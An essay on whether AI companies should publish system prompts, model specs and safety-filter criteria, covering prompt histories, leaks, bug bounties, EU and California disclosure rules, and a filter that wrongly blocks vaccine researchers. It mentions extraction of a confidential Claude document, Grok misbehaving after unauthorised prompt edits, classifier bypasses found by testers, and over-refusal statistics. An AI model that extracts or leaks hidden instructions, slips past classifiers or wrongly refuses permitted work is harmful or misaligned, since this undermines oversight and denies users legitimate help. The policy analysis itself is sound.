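Simon Willison, a software developer, keeps a dated history of Claude's published system prompts so that anyone can see what has changed. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor. The new prompt has a long section on copyright and drops several rules meant to keep users from becoming dependent on the assistant. Outsiders could hardly have spotted that those rules were gone if Anthropic had kept both prompts secret.

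Willison also tested one of the new rules. In an example in the published prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the assistant declines to draw the famous character but offers an original one. Willison sent the same request and got almost the same reply. This was a small test on an example the developer wrote, but it shows how publishing a rule lets outsiders compare it with the product's behavior.

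He also found gaps. The prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two other Anthropic products, are missing. When he asked Fable 5.1 about its ability to end abusive conversations, its answer described rules that aren't in the published prompt and attributed them to extra text that the app adds for particular features. The model's account of its instructions could be wrong, but Anthropic acknowledges that some versions are unpublished.

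xAI, now called SpaceXAI, began publishing Grok's prompts after two embarrassing incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, unauthorised changes to the prompt caused political censorship in February 2025 and led Grok to make racially charged statements that May. Igor Babuschkin of xAI, whom Willison quotes, said the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do.

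The company hasn't always kept the published version current. In July 2025 it blamed antisemitic output from Grok partly on a line in the system prompt, but Willison couldn't find that line in the published history. He pointed out that the company was updating the collection by hand and suggested publishing each new prompt automatically. In September 2026 SpaceXAI's GitHub page showed no update to the prompts since November 18, 2025. An out-of-date rule can mislead honest readers who assume it still applies, while an attacker can test whether it does.

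That may be why Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish its chat products' prompts, even though the old Grok prompts were still online.

OpenAI publishes general rules instead of system prompts. Its Model Spec first appeared in May 2024 and runs to about 28,000 words. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an update on August 18, 2026. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but not every detail of how the company produces it. The Spec also leaves out some internal policy distinctions and doesn't fully describe the monitoring and enforcement around the model.

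An attacker who reads the Model Spec learns what OpenAI's models should refuse, but not how a classifier decides that a message belongs to a forbidden category. The rules may also differ from how current models behave, because OpenAI usually writes them for behaviour it expects to reach within three months. The document includes examples of good and bad answers to difficult requests, often close to the line between the two. These examples help honest users most because they clarify cases that a general principle leaves open, but they could help someone looking for the line for the same reason.

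Developers can't always choose when such documents become public. In 2025 someone extracted from Claude Opus 4.5 an internal document of about 14,000 tokens on Claude's character and values, and Anthropic confirmed that it was authentic. Anthropic had used the text in training, so the model could reproduce it even though it wasn't in the prompt. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

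Many companies also withhold information that would help attackers far less than a rule set would. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a study of 30 AI agents. Only four have their own published *system card*, a formal document on safety and testing. Developers disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no data from outside testers for 23. A developer might have good security reasons to omit a filter's criteria or the text of a successful attack from a system card. It is harder to justify omitting the overall failure rate on those grounds, because an attacker can't learn what to type from it.

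### Whether a leaked prompt counts as a bug

Many companies run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the rules show what each company considers a flaw. Google's criteria of October 2023 accepted a report of an extracted prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Microsoft's bounty for the AI features in Bing, launched the same month, was broader and covered revealing Bing's internal prompts. Both companies have since revised their programmes, so these rules are evidence only of how they saw the problem in 2023.

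Google's condition fits OWASP's view that the leak itself isn't the main risk. Under such a rule, the bank's redesigned prompt contains no passwords or customer data, so a tester who extracted it would earn nothing. If she then used the tool descriptions to find a missing permission check on the server, the bank should pay her for that.

A company that pays for any extracted prompt learns which extraction methods work, and it may hear about them before criminals use them on prompts that contain secrets. But it would also receive many reports about text it could have published itself.

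### What the law allows companies to withhold

The EU code of practice is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, requires the company's Model Report to describe how the company intends the model to behave, list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and provide the system prompt.

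That report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. Under the code, a company has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and it may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral can therefore sign the code without publishing their prompts.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on new models. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, so readers can at least see that something is missing. They must also keep the unredacted text for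 five years.

Legislators faced the same problem with the US Freedom of Information Act, which applies to federal agencies but not to AI companies. Exemption 7(E) lets an agency withhold records compiled for law enforcement if they would reveal techniques and procedures for investigations or prosecutions. It also covers guidelines for investigations or prosecutions, if disclosing them could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law. A tax authority could use the exemption to hide the amount above which it looks more closely at a deduction, much as the bank hides its $1,500 review threshold.

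Someone who thinks an agency is abusing the exemption can go to court, where the judge can read the withheld document in private. An agency, like a company, may say that secrecy protects the public when it mainly prevents embarrassment. To address that risk, the EU code has developers give the regulator the fuller report from the start, while SB 53 relies more on developers explaining their redactions.

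### The claim to know the rule

Openness can also be defended on grounds other than security. There are two reasons people might have a right to know a rule, even if publishing it made a filter somewhat easier to beat.

One reason to publish a rule is fairness to the people it affects. If they don't know the rule, they can't follow it, dispute it, or tell whether the company applied it correctly. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing the Model Spec, arguing that people need to understand how and why an AI system treats them as it does, so that they can raise concerns about unfairness.

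Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check safeguards. A company may claim that its filter blocks only dangerous requests, but a researcher who doesn't know the rule or the error rate has to take the company's word for it. The Future of Life Institute argues that undisclosed system prompts make it hard for outside experts to verify safety claims or replicate results.

The claim is stronger when more is at stake and when the person can't go elsewhere. Hall and colleagues mention AI in health care, child custody and bail decisions, where a mistake can change somebody's life. If a bank's software freezes a customer's account, she may be unable to pay her rent, whereas someone whose chatbot refuses to write a poem can try another chatbot.

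A customer can reasonably ask why her bank froze her account, but that doesn't entitle her to read the bank's whole rule set. She needs the reason, the evidence behind it, and a person who can reverse the decision. In most cases she could challenge a mistake without learning what else would have triggered a freeze.

Explaining each refusal to the customer isn't enough when the rule itself is unfair. Suppose the bank's filter blocks messages in Polish three times as often as messages in English. Each Polish-speaking customer might get a plausible explanation for her refusal, and none would see the pattern. To find it, somebody would have to compare error rates across languages. The bank could publish those rates without publishing the filter's criteria, or let an outside auditor calculate them.

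### When people game a published rule

The main argument against publishing criteria is that people game them. Once they know what a rule measures, they change that and nothing else. For example, if a filter blocks messages that contain certain words, a scammer who reads the list will use other words to run the same scam.

The harm from publishing a rule depends on how easily someone can satisfy it without serving its purpose. A driving examiner can announce that the test includes parallel parking, because the easiest way to pass is to learn to park. A bank can publish the rule that only account holders may see a balance, because a thief can't become an account holder by rewording her request. Publishing a list of blocked words is more harmful, because anyone can avoid a listed word in seconds.

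The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when a rule relies on a proxy that is easy to game, and weak when people can meet the rule only by behaving as the company wants. But a rule that depends on secrecy may itself be a poor one, because patient attackers could work out a word list, for example, by probing the system.

### A filter that blocks the wrong researchers

Both arguments apply to a filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses. If a virologist who works on vaccines asks how a virus enters human cells and the assistant refuses without giving a reason, she can't tell whether the company forbids the topic, the filter misread her question, or the product has a fault. OpenAI says that publishing how a model is meant to behave helps people tell a bug from a feature, but she has no published description to check the refusal against.

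Suppose 1,000 researchers like her use the assistant, along with 10 people who want to do harm. The company could disclose nothing, tell blocked users which topic caused the refusal and let them appeal to a staff member, or publish the exact criteria. The figures below are invented.

| What the company discloses | Researchers still blocked | Harmful users who get through |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 1 |
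| The topic, with an appeal | 60 | 2 |
| The exact criteria | 20 | 7 |

Naming the topic and allowing an appeal unblocks 140 researchers, but one more harmful user gets through by lying to the staff. Publishing the exact criteria instead unblocks another 40 researchers and lets through five more harmful users. This is worthwhile only if one harmful user does less damage than wrongly blocking eight researchers. That might be true for a filter on song lyrics, but it is very unlikely for one on dangerous viruses.

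By the same reasoning, even the appeal would be a mistake if one harmful user did more damage than 140 wrongful refusals, which is quite possible if the answer could help someone make a weapon. The company could then require proof that is hard to fake, such as confirmation from the researcher's university that she works there. If that stopped the one extra harmful user without stopping the researchers, the appeal would no longer make the filter less safe. The company could publish this requirement because knowing it wouldn't give anyone a university job, though the requirement would exclude honest researchers who work alone.

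The accountability argument still applies here, because without outside pressure the company might never have measured how many researchers it blocks. The company could publish that figure, 200 in 1,000, and keep the criteria secret. Sharma and colleagues similarly reported how much of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot their prototype refused. Outsiders can use such a figure to argue that a filter blocks too much, but it gives an attacker almost no help in getting past the filter.

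### Confidential testing and who chooses the testers

A developer can compromise by showing the full criteria to a few vetted testers in confidence. Anthropic did this with the government teams at CAISI and UK AISI, and the inside information helped them find serious flaws in its classifiers. The company also runs public bug bounties because they bring in many reports from people with varied skills, though expert teams are better at finding complicated attacks.

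The researcher who got the unexplained refusal would gain from this arrangement only if the testers looked for refusals like hers. The weaknesses Anthropic lists in its account of the government tests are all ways to get past the classifiers. A team looking for harmful requests that get through may never notice harmless ones that are blocked, and fixing the weaknesses it finds may make wrongful refusals more common. A company that wants to check for both kinds of error should invite working virologists as well as professional attackers to test the system.

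The public also has to trust the testers and whoever selected them. A company that chooses its own testers can pick people who are likely to be lenient, and testers may be lenient because they hope to be invited back. Anthropic's work with the two governments was voluntary, and its account contains no sign that the company would have to continue if the findings became embarrassing.

Government testing doesn't remove this problem, because the public may not know what the testers agreed to do. In 2026 the US government announced a voluntary review of powerful new models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who called it "egregious" that the administration was classifying the details of how the review would work. Companies may have good reasons to keep the findings confidential for a while, but a test is much harder to trust if even its terms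 are secret.

A company could make confidential testing easier to trust without revealing its criteria. It could let an outside body choose the testers, then publish their names, who paid them, how long they had and what they weren't allowed to see. The testers could publish their conclusions without the company's approval, after a fixed delay for repairs. If the company objected to a passage, a regulator could read the full version and decide whether the passage would help an attacker.
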